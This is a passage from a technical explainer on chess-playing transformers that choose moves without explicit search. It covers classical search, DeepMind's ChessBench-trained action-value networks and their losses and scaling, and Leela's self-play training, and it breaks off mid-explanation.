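# Grandmaster-level chess from transformers that play without explicit search

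## How chess programs choose moves, and what "without search" means

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. Since the 1950s, nearly all strong engines have found their moves by searching. They work through positions that could arise later in the game, score them, and play the move that leads to the best outcome they can force. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves this way, as does Stockfish, the free engine at the top of today's computer rating lists.

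A few neural networks now play at about the level of a grandmaster, the highest title in human chess, without searching when they choose a move. Most belong to two families. Google DeepMind trained one family on the engine Stockfish's judgements of positions from human games, as Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The other comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source engine that normally searches but whose networks can also play alone. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts these networks at grandmaster level without search too. Both families learned from material produced by engines that search, so "without search" refers only to run time, when the network chooses a move.

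### Search on a small tree

The classical chess program has two main parts. A search function generates possible continuations, and an evaluation function gives each resulting position a number. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

A crude evaluation function counts material. It scores a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5, and a queen as 9, then subtracts Black's total from White's. Suppose the totals are equal and White is choosing between three candidate moves.

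| White's move | Count after the move | Black's most damaging reply | Count after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | +3 | Pawn takes queen | −6 |
| Rook takes pawn | +1 | Nothing to capture | +1 |
| Bishop retreats | 0 | Nothing to capture | 0 |

A program that stops at the second column takes the knight and loses its queen. If it also generates Black's replies, it scores each White move by the lowest count Black can force, then picks the move with the highest score. Here that move is rook takes pawn, which scores +1. This rule is called minimax. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides, which here starts with the rook's capture. Researchers who study these networks usually count each player's turn as one move, so White's next turn after Black's reply is the third move.

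The program has to check every reply, including those that look bad, because, as Plaat notes, a move that seems harmless can conceal a deep attack. The number of positions therefore grows quickly. A typical position has roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 positions after two moves, 810,000 after four and 729 million after six. In 2017 Stockfish examined some 70 million positions a second on a large machine. At that speed, a plain search eight moves deep would take more than two and a half hours.

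Stockfish searches much deeper than this by skipping most of the tree. Its basic method is alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer as minimax with less work. In the example, suppose the program examines the rook's capture first and finds that it guarantees White at least +1. It then examines the queen's capture, and the first reply it tries is pawn takes queen, for −6. That reply already makes the queen's capture worse for White than the rook's, so the program skips Black's other replies. How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with the queen's capture, it would have had no earlier score to compare with −6 and couldn't have skipped those replies.

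So engines do a lot of work to try good moves first. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the Stockfish of that time in detail. It ran a shallow search to sort the moves for the next, deeper one. It followed checks further than usual and cut unpromising lines short, using rules of thumb that, unlike alpha-beta itself, can go wrong. Before scoring a position, it also played out the pending captures so that it didn't count material in the middle of an exchange. This step, called quiescence search, would have been enough to save the queen in the table above.

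The evaluation function in that version was a weighted sum of features that people had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish has since replaced it with a neural network small and fast enough to run millions of times a second. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team trained this network on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a strong Leela network. Since Stockfish uses a neural network and also searches, having a network doesn't distinguish players that work without search from engines that search.

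### Search with a network as guide

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced, relies much more on its network. The network takes a position *s* and returns (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*). The policy **p** gives a probability to each legal move. The value *v* is the expected result of the game, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. AlphaZero and Leela produce these with two output parts, or heads, on one shared body, though people often call the heads a policy network and a value network. Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for win, draw and loss. Leela typically also has a third head that estimates how many moves the game has left, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Overview* of its software.

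The program uses the network within Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes as a loop. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree it has built so far until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. At each step down, it favours moves with a high average value so far and a high policy probability, with a bonus for moves it has visited little. The network evaluates the new position, and the program passes the value back up the path, updating each position's average value and visit count. It then starts again from the current position. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

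On the small tree, a poor policy might put most of its probability on queen takes knight, so the first visits go to that move. One of them continues with pawn takes queen and reaches a position valued as nearly lost for White, which lowers the average for the queen's capture. Later visits increasingly go to the rook's capture, which ends up with the highest visit count.

Unlike minimax, this procedure averages its evaluations. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks because their errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, whereas minimax passes the biggest error up to the root. They did not test this explanation separately. In a 100-game match at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so more accurate evaluation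 of each position made up for nearly a thousandfold less searching. The next question is how well a program can play if it evaluates only one position, or thirty, before moving.

### Inside the network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are set during training. Leela's networks were once a type common in image recognition but are now transformers, the type used in modern language models.

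A transformer works on a list of tokens. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. Leela's transformer has 64 tokens, one for each square of the board, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. DeepMind's transformer reads a text description of the position instead. Each of Leela's tokens starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what is on that square, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

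In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vectors as a shared channel called the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier layers. In experiments, researchers can stop at a chosen layer and square and read or replace the vector there.

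An attention head can be written in one line. For token *i* it computes

*r<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *A<sub>ij</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*

where *v<sub>j</sub>* is what the head reads from token *j*, and the weights *A<sub>ij</sub>*, which sum to 1 over *j*, set how much of it goes to token *i*. With 64 squares a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. One head might carry information about a bishop on b2 to h8, at the other end of its diagonal.

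The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, 360 heads and 109 million parameters. It computes a move's score from the final vectors on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Relevant information about the rest of the board, such as whether a pawn guards the target square, has to reach those two squares through attention in the 15 layers.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and its length is fixed. The network applies the same 15 layers to an ending with only kings and pawns as to a position full of sacrifices, and later layers cannot pass information back to earlier ones. A search, by contrast, can continue for as long as the clock allows.

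### Four things that get run together

In policy-only play, the program runs the network once on the current position and plays the move to which the network assigns the highest probability. Leela's software offers this as a setting called "policyhead".

In value maximisation, the program evaluates each legal move once, about thirty in a typical position, and plays the one with the best result. Leela's setting for this is "valuehead". Ruoss and colleagues use two versions. In the first, the program makes each legal move on an internal board and chooses the position whose value is worst for the opponent. In the second, the network takes the position and a move together and predicts the action-value, the estimated chance of winning after that move, so the program doesn't need to construct the next position.

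One could fairly call value maximisation a search one move deep, and Leela Chess Zero lists both settings under "search algorithms". But the program generates no replies. It stops at the second column of the table, where material counting lost a queen. If it still avoids queen takes knight, the network's evaluation of the position after the capture must already account for the pawn. Ruoss and colleagues call both versions searchless because their playing strength depends entirely on the quality of the predictions.

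Stockfish and the full Leela engine use explicit search. A program outside the network generates future positions, has them evaluated, and compares the results before choosing a move. "Leela" can mean either the whole engine or the network inside it, and a rating for one is a poor guide to the other's strength.

Look-ahead inside the network is a hypothesis about how the network computes its outputs, while the other three describe how a program uses those outputs. A network would be using learned look-ahead if, for example, a forward pass represented the third move of a line and used it to choose the first. Learned search is a stronger hypothesis, in which the network compares several alternative lines internally. Turning off MCTS removes the search around the network but doesn't change the network itself, so a program that plays without search may still look ahead.

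### Ratings and puzzles

Chess measures strength by Elo ratings, in which only differences carry meaning. If *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, works through the case of a 1950 player against a 1750 player. For the stronger player *d* is −200, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>), or about 0.76. Over 100 games that could be 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. In over-the-board chess the threshold for the grandmaster title is 2500 on the list of FIDE, the international federation, plus qualifying tournament results.

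Adding 500 points to everyone's rating in a group would leave every prediction unchanged, so the level of ratings is a convention that can differ between pools of players. Pools also differ in who plays in them. FIDE uses Elo's system. Lichess, the free chess site where researchers test many of these networks, uses a successor called Glicko-2 and starts newcomers at 1500. The Buffalo notes estimate that Chess.com's ratings run more than 200 points above FIDE's. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* page states that ratings from different sites are not comparable.

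*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of language models and chess, lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, both from a computer rating list in April 2026, alongside the 2895 that DeepMind's largest transformer reached in fast games on Lichess. The 208-point gap between the two engines implies that Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela under that list's conditions. The gap between either engine and the transformer can't be interpreted this way, because the computer list and Lichess rate different pools of players.

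Puzzles are the other common test of playing strength. A puzzle is a position with one clearly winning move and a known solution line, usually from the Lichess database. Puzzles avoid the problem of rating pools, but they test sharp tactical positions, which are only part of a game.

### The question

Ruoss and colleagues ask how strong a network can get if planning is "amortized", meaning that consequences are worked out during training and the player only reads off the result. Games and puzzles can be used to test whether judgements made without run-time search reach expert strength, or even match the engines that search.

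It is harder to say how a network makes such judgements. Jenner and colleagues contrast two possibilities, learned algorithms such as look-ahead and large collections of simple heuristics. A heuristic judges a position from its present features without working out any continuation. For example, a network could learn to favour knight forks just from the geometry of a knight attacking two pieces at once. Similarly, the rule "don't leave the queen where a pawn attacks it" is enough to reject the bad capture in the small tree without considering any replies. A network that plays the right move may have followed the line or recognised the pattern, and its score would be the same either way. Even a high rating therefore can't show whether strong searchless play is "only heuristics", because that depends on the computation inside the forward pass.

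## DeepMind's transformer: learning Stockfish's judgements

DeepMind trained its networks by ordinary supervised learning. A training program gives the network an example, compares the output with a known answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. Here the examples are chess positions, and Stockfish supplies the answers. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of *Amortized Planning*, first described the method. *Amortized Planning*, presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, used the same data but extended some of the tests and changed the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

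*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a critical blog post, explains that the network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after a given move, rather than to copy moves from grandmaster games. Lichess users of widely varying strength played most of the games behind the training data. Training used only the positions from those games and ignored who won.

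### Fifteen billion evaluations

The researchers downloaded 10 million games from February 2023, extracted every position and removed duplicates. That left about 530 million positions, or 53 per game. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on each position to estimate its value, and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the value of playing it. The positions averaged 29 legal moves each, which gave 15.3 billion move evaluations. A single processor would have needed about 8,680 days, or nearly 24 years.

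The resulting dataset is called ChessBench. Google DeepMind's public code repository for the project, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), offers it for download together with the trained networks. The move evaluations take up 1.1 terabytes and the position values 36 gigabytes.

All the search in this system happens during labelling. In the small tree from the previous section, Stockfish searches past the pawn's recapture, so its label for queen takes knight is low. The network receives the position, the move and the low number, but not the recapture or any other part of the line that made the number low.

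Stockfish scored every legal move, and most moves in most positions make things worse, so the labels are skewed towards the losing end of the scale. Including the bad moves is useful for training because the network also has to score every legal move when it plays, and a network trained only on sensible moves might greatly overrate a bad one.

The labels are imperfect. Fifty milliseconds is a short search, though enough for Stockfish to play very strongly. Ruoss and colleagues also didn't clear Stockfish's cache of earlier results between moves, which made its evaluations slightly weaker for the moves it considered first. And a time limit makes the quality of a label depend on the speed of the machine. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own network on ChessBench but couldn't reproduce the labelling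 engine exactly, because its strength depended on DeepMind's chips.

### From centipawns to a win percentage

Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted them to a percentage with a formula from Lichess:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

For an advantage of one pawn, the exponent is −0.368, exp(−0.368) is about 0.692, and 100 / 1.692 is about 59.1. If Stockfish's scores for the three moves in the small tree match the material counts after Black's best reply, the labels are:

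| White's move | Stockfish's score in centipawns | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rook takes pawn | +100 | 59.1% |
| Bishop retreats | 0 | 50.0% |
| Queen takes knight | −600 | 9.9% |

The constant in the formula comes from human games. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), by the programmer who fitted the curve, describes a sample of 75,000 data points from games between players rated 2300 or higher. A Lichess forum user pointed out in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* that Stockfish's own documentation uses a much steeper scale. On that scale, a one-pawn advantage means a win about half the time and a draw nearly all the rest. A label of 59% is therefore closer to the score a strong human could expect from the position, counting a draw as half a win, than to Stockfish's own chance of winning.

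The choice of curve doesn't change which move has the highest label, because a higher centipawn score always gives a higher percentage. But it does change which errors matter in training. A fall from +300 to 0 lowers the percentage by 25 points, while a fall from +900 to +600 lowers it by about 6. Lichess says it uses the scale because losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but nearly irrelevant in one that is already won. Training on percentages therefore gives the most weight to accuracy in positions where the result is still open.

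### What the network reads

The transformer takes the position as a string of 77 characters, one token each. The string is a padded form of FEN, the standard one-line notation for a chess position. The first 64 characters give the contents of the squares, with a full stop for an empty one. One character gives the side to move, four give the remaining castling rights, and two mark a square where an en passant capture is possible (a special pawn capture, available for one turn only). The rest hold two move counters, one of them for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The string doesn't record earlier positions, so the network can't detect when a position is about to repeat.

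The program adds one more token to specify which move the network should evaluate. Ruoss and colleagues listed every move from one square to another that could ever be legal in chess, 1,968 in all. They sorted the list alphabetically and used each move's position in it as its token. A final placeholder token, where the network gives its answer, brings the total to 79.

Very little of this reflects the geometry of chess. Nothing in the input marks e4 as the square in front of e3, or the move from e2 to e4 as a longer version of the move from e2 to e3. The network has to learn such relations from the data. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chessformer* that many chess architectures fit the board badly in this way. Their network builds in more of the geometry by adapting attention to the layout of the board and scoring each move by pairing its starting square with its destination.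 DeepMind's plain design suited its question, which was how far a general method could go without help specific to chess.

The largest DeepMind network has about 270 million parameters in 16 layers, with 8 attention heads per layer, and represents every token as a vector of 1,024 numbers. The design comes from language models, which can only use earlier words, but Ruoss and colleagues let every token attend to every other. They trained the network on 128 of Google's AI chips, using 4,096 evaluations per step. The preprint gives the length of training as 10 million steps in one place and 20 million in another. The network therefore trained on each evaluation only a few times, 2.7 on average for 10 million steps or 5.4 for 20 million.

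### Predicting a bin instead of a number

Ruoss and colleagues divided the range of win percentages, from 0% to 100%, into 128 equal bins and trained the network to give each bin a probability. This makes the task a classification problem, as next-word prediction is for language models. The more obvious method is to train the network to output one number and penalise the squared difference from the label. To get a single number from the bins, the program averages their values, weighted by their probabilities.

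Each bin is about 0.78 percentage points wide. Near equality, that is roughly 8 centipawns, a smaller difference than most players would care about. The bins are very coarse in centipawns at the top of the scale. The last one contains every evaluation above about +1,316 and every forced mate, so the network cannot distinguish a quick win from a slow one.

In the preprint, the correct answer was a single bin. The label 59.1% falls in the 76th bin, which runs from 58.6% to 59.4%, and training pushed the network to put all its probability there. This ignores the order of the bins. Predictions in the 77th bin and the 5th count as equally wrong, although the first is off by less than a percentage point and the second by more than fifty.

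The conference version used a smoothed target called HL-Gauss, which places a small bell curve over the label and gives each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it. If *y* is the label as a fraction, *K* the number of bins and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, bin *i* gets the target probability

*q<sub>i</sub>* = Φ((*i*/*K* − *y*)/σ) − Φ(((*i* − 1)/*K* − *y*)/σ)

and training minimises −Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the network's probability for that bin. The width σ is 0.75/*K*, or three quarters of a bin. For the label 59.1%, the 76th bin gets about 49% of the target, the bin above it 28% and the bin below it 18%, with nearly all the rest going to the next bin on either side. (The conference version prints σ as roughly 0.05. With 128 bins it works out at 0.006, and a curve with σ at 0.05 would cover nearly forty bins, so the printed figure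 looks like a slip.)

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, tried the change on the same task. They trained networks of three sizes on the 15 billion evaluations, once with single-bin targets and once with HL-Gauss, and tested them on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. HL-Gauss did better, and with it the 270-million-parameter network nearly matched AlphaZero with 400 search simulations per move. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024), which studies the method outside chess, found that too few bins hurt accuracy, many bins did not cause overfitting, and error rose when σ was too small or too large.

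In chess, the evidence for classification over plain squared error is mixed. Farebrother and colleagues left squared error out of their chess experiment, saying that Ruoss and colleagues had already shown it to be worse. But in the preprint's comparison, the model trained with squared error solved slightly more puzzles (82.6% against 81.3%). The model trained with classification was better at picking Stockfish's preferred move (62.3% against 58.9%) and at ranking the legal moves.

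A one-point difference in puzzle scores means little here. The preprint's comparisons mostly vary one setting at a time around a default, a network of 9 million parameters trained on 1 million games. This default set-up, which appears to be the same each time, scores between 81.3% and 83.3% on puzzles, depending on the comparison. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that more bins help, but their networks score 83.0% with 16 bins, 84.4% with 64 and 83.7% with 256. These scores are within the default's range or barely outside it.

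### Three targets and three ways to choose a move

ChessBench has the data to train three kinds of network, which predict different things and need different rules for turning their predictions into a move.

An action-value network takes a position *s* and a move *a*, and predicts the bin that contains Stockfish's win percentage after that move. The program plays the legal move with the highest expected value:

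move = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> *Q̂*(*s*, *a*), where *Q̂*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) *z<sub>i</sub>*

and *z<sub>i</sub>* is the value of bin *i*. This is the version that Ruoss and colleagues trained at full scale.

A state-value network takes only a position and predicts the win percentage for the side to move. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the position after move *a*, with the opponent to move, the rule is:

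move = argmin<sub>*a*</sub> *V̂*(*T*(*s*, *a*))

In the preprint, Ruoss and colleagues held back from calling this version "without search", because the program has to construct the next positions.

The last option is behavioural cloning, which means copying an expert's choices. The network takes a position and gives a probability to each of the 1,968 possible moves, and training pushes it towards the one move that Stockfish scored highest. The program then plays

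move = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a* | *s*)

This is policy-only play, which takes one forward pass per move. The two value networks need about 30 passes, one for each legal move, though a chip can process them together.

Ruoss and colleagues used the 9-million-parameter network to compare the targets. The Elo figures below come from tournaments among the three players, with the cloning network's rating set to zero.

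| Target | Training examples from 1 million games | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's top move chosen | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | 55 million | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | 55 million | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network is clearly the strongest when all three learn from the same games, but each position gives it about 29 training examples and the others only one. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three on 40 million examples each, the action-value and state-value networks were level, with a 12-point gap well inside the margin of error of about 22. The action-value network's advantage therefore comes from getting more training examples out of each game, rather than from move values being better to learn from.

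Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every example of either kind, so a position's full set of action-values took 29 times as much engine time as its state-value. Games were plentiful, with more than 87 million played on Lichess in June 2022 alone. These results suggest that, with a fixed amount of Stockfish time, one could label more positions once each and do about as well.

Behavioural cloning stays far behind even with equal data. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to how little information each label contains. For the small tree, the cloning network learns only that rook takes pawn is the best move, not that retreating the bishop is nearly as good or that taking the knight is a disaster. They suspect that training on probabilities derived from Stockfish's scores for all the moves would close most of the gap, but they did not try it.

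A larger network doesn't obviously make up for this. Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter cloning network on nearly all the best-move data in ChessBench, and it solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles, compared with 65.7% for DeepMind's small cloning network. The two groups used different puzzles, and Mészáros and colleagues used far fewer examples per training step, so their network processed about half as many in total. The comparison is therefore loose, but it suggests that size alone doesn't explain the strength of DeepMind's best model.

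### More data and larger networks

Ruoss and colleagues trained action-value networks of three sizes on all 10 million games. The preprint reports these scores, which predate the change to HL-Gauss.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's top move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 8 | 256 | 85.5% | 64.2% |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 | 92.1% | 68.5% |
| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 | 93.5% | 69.4% |

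To solve a puzzle, the network has to find every move of the solution. It chooses each move anew from the current position.

The figures in the last column look low for a player of this strength because the measure is harsh. Many positions have several moves of nearly equal value, and Stockfish's choice among them can change if it searches slightly longer. Mészáros and colleagues checked how often Stockfish 17, a newer version, agrees with ChessBench's best-move labels. It chose the labelled move in 61 to 64 of 100 sampled positions under most of the settings they tried, including searches far longer than 50 milliseconds. The sample is small and isn't the one DeepMind used, but the result suggests that a network matching the labels 69% of the time has little room to improve on this measure, and that many of its misses are good moves.

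Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters adds almost seven points on puzzles, and doubling the size from there adds a little over one. In smaller experiments, Ruoss and colleagues also varied the amount of data, training networks of 400,000 to 34 million parameters on 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million games. More games helped networks of every size. On 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, meaning that their error on the training data kept falling while their error on new positions rose. This did not happen with 100,000 games.

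Data and network size have to grow together. The 9-million-parameter network solved about 83% of puzzles after training on 1 million games, and only 85.5% after training for longer on 10 million. A network fifteen times larger gained far more from the same 10 million games.

The method also needs more data than some alternatives. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) predicts Stockfish's state-values by having a language model write short programs that compute features of a position, which a simple model then combines. With 200,000 positions, these models compared favourably with a DeepMind-style transformer trained on 50 million. That transformer had a tenth of DeepMind's state-value data, so the comparison doesn't cover the full-scale networks. It does show that a transformer may need many examples to discover features that a program can express in a few lines.

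None of the networks matched Stockfish. In the preprint, Ruoss and colleagues wrote that all their scaling experiments suggested the gap would eventually close, though they did not claim this was certain. Google DeepMind was more cautious in its later repository summary, writing that perfect distillation, in which a network reproduces Stockfish's outputs exactly, was still out of reach.

### Depth, sampling and Stockfish's thinking time

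The number of layers matters because a search repeats the same step many times, and a transformer could in principle do something similar by carrying out one step per layer. A deeper network would then have room for a longer calculation. To test depth separately from size, Ruoss and colleagues made the shallow networks wider, so that all the networks had the same number of parameters.

In the preprint, puzzle accuracy rose from 62.3% with 2 layers to 76.2% with 4 and 81.3% with 8, and was 80.4% with 16. In the conference version, which went up to 32 layers, the best score was 81.3% with 16 layers, against 79.5% with both 8 and 32. So depth helps a great deal at first and stops helping somewhere between 8 and 16 layers. The exact point is uncertain because the differences between the top scores are no larger than the variation between runs, and because the 4-layer network in the conference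 version oddly scored 40.5%, below the 2-layer network's 54.7%.

This pattern would fit a network that needs several steps of internal calculation, but it would also fit other explanations. Even a fairly simple heuristic can take several layers, because information has to travel between squares before the network can apply it. A test at 9 million parameters also can't show what extra depth would do for a much larger network, because at that size a deeper network has to be narrower.

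How training positions were sampled had a larger effect than any other setting outside the network. The starting position occurs in every game and popular openings recur often, whereas most later positions occur only once. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicates, which gave every distinct position the same weight. When they restored the natural frequencies, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, and the share of test positions where the network chose Stockfish's top move fell from 63.0% to 48.2%. They attribute this to a loss of diversity, since a network trained repeatedly on the same openings has fewer chances to learn about other positions. Part of the drop in agreement with Stockfish may have another cause, because the test positions also had no duplicates and so resembled the uniform training data more closely. That explanation works less well for the puzzles, which come from a separate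 collection.

Giving Stockfish more time to evaluate each training position made no clear difference to the networks' strength. Ruoss and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds per evaluation, and the resulting networks solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles. A network with 9 million parameters probably can't reproduce even the 0.05-second evaluations closely enough for more accurate ones to help. It is unclear whether the same holds for the 270-million-parameter network, which matches Stockfish much more closely.

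### How much could be memory

Ruoss and colleagues argue that their networks' strength does not come simply from having seen most test positions during training. Of the positions in their test games, which come from a different month, 14.7% also occur among the 530 million training positions, mostly from the opening. The overlap is 1.33% for the 10,000 puzzle positions. If the largest network had solved all the overlapping puzzles from memory, leaving them out would lower its score of 93.5% by only about a tenth of a point.

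The network is also too small to store all the labels. Its 270 million parameters take up 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the 15.3 billion labels would need 1.9 gigabytes even at one bit each, without recording which position each label belongs to. The network therefore has to compress the labels by finding regularities.

The loss curves are perhaps the best evidence against memorisation. A network that relied on memorised answers would do much better on positions from its training than on new ones, as the larger networks trained on 10,000 games did. Ruoss and colleagues saw no overfitting in the three networks they trained on the full dataset. Even the opening moves are unlikely to have been learned by rote in the usual sense, because duplicates were removed and the starting position came up only a handful of times in training for each of its 20 legal moves.

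This rules out a lookup table, but the overlap count uses a strict definition of a repeated position. If a single pawn stands on a different square, the position counts as new, even when the same sacrifice works for the same reason. The puzzles are also less independent of the training data than the 1.33% figure suggests. According to *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), Lichess makes them with a program that runs Stockfish over games from the site and picks out suitable positions. Lichess also uses its win-percentage scale to check that a puzzle has only one winning solution. The network is therefore tested on new positions from the same site as its training games, with answers from an earlier version of the engine that labelled its training data.

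Mészáros and colleagues set a harder test, using kinds of position that their cloning network had not seen in training. They removed from the training data every position where a side has more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes a new piece, and they made up less than half a percent of the data. The network solved 54.7% of puzzles with these positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. Nothing in the program forced it to play legally, but 99.6% of its moves in this test were legal. The illegal ones were all attempts to move a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack.

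On positions of the same unfamiliar types that nobody had selected as puzzles, the network's moves were still mostly legal but matched Stockfish's less often. For boards with extra pieces, it chose Stockfish's top move 30.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% on ordinary test positions. Some of that drop is expected, because a side with three queens often has many ways to win. That doesn't explain the results on the most extreme boards, which had up to four rooks and fifteen knights on one side. There, 90.2% of the moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best.

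DeepMind's own test beyond familiar positions used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start of the game. The pieces move as usual and the positions look more ordinary as the game goes on, but opening knowledge is useless. The 9-million-parameter network, rated 2054 on Lichess in normal chess, reached only 1539 in Chess960, and Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the shift was too great for their models. They did not report a result for the largest network. At least in the small network, then, good judgement depended heavily on positions resembling those that people reach in ordinary games, though not on having seen the exact position before.

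## Leela's networks: trained by search, played without it

Leela's networks learn from games the engine plays against itself with search switched on, not from human games or Stockfish. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the "Zero" in its name means that the project supplies only the rules of chess, and not even the idea that having more pieces is good.

### The training loop

Leela's training loop follows AlphaZero's. A network with random parameters guides MCTS, and the resulting engine plays many games against itself. For each position, the program records how often the search visited each move and, once the game ends, the result. Training then moves the network's policy towards the visit counts and its value towards the result. The improved network guides the next round of games. This can keep working because the search usually corrects some of the network's mistakes, which gives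 the network a slightly better player to copy.

At each step down the tree, the search follows the move with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give it as

score(*a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

where *Q* is the average value of the visits to move *a* so far, *P* is the policy's probability for it, *N* counts visits, and *c* is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The second part is a bonus for moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected. It shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly as other moves collect them.

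Take the small tree again, with *c* = 2 and a policy that wrongly prefers the queen's capture. Suppose the position right after that capture looks good to the network (+0.5), but every later visit continues with pawn takes queen and brings back −0.8. Visits to the rook's capture bring back +0.1 and visits to the bishop's retreat bring back 0. Moves without visits start with *Q* = 0. After 16 visits, the rule gives these numbers:

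| White's move | Policy *P* | Visits *N* | Average *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | 0.60 | 5 | −0.54 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Rook takes pawn | 0.30 | 9 | +0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Bishop retreats | 0.10 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The next visit goes to the rook's capture. If the search stopped here, the policy's training target would be each move's share of the visits:

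π(*a*) = *N*(*s*, *a*) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)

That gives 31% for the queen's capture, 56% for the rook's and 13% for the retreat, compared with 60%, 30% and 10% in the policy. Monroe and colleagues describe a Leela training run from April 2024 that used 600 visits per move, far more than the 16 here. With 600 visits in this example, the rook's capture would get about 89% of the target and the blunder only about 5%.

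Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

loss = −Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) − Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *z*(*o*) log *v*(*o*)

The first term compares the network's policy *p* with the target π. For the 16-visit target, it is 1.12 with the original policy and would fall to 0.95, its lowest possible value, if the policy matched the target exactly. The second term compares the value head's probabilities *v* for a win, draw and loss with the actual result *z*, which is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other two. If White went on to win and the network had given that a 40% chance, this term is −log 0.4, or 0.92. AlphaZero's value was a single number, so Silver and colleagues used the squared difference between it and the result.

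The game result is a noisy label because every position in a game gets the same one, even those before a decisive blunder. Oracle had investigated training the value head instead on the average value the search found for the position, an alternative that *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018) discusses.

### A compressed record of the search

The policy term trains the network to predict in one forward pass what the search produced from hundreds of evaluations. Like DeepMind's labels, the target omits the lines of play that led to its numbers, so the network has to find something in the position itself that can substitute for seeing the pawn's recapture.

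The visit counts carry more information than a single best move, which was the only training target for DeepMind's behavioural cloning network. In the example, Leela's policy head learns from the counts that the rook's capture is best and that the retreat is also playable.

Miłosz and colleagues explain why the network keeps this breadth. The policy loss can be split into two parts:

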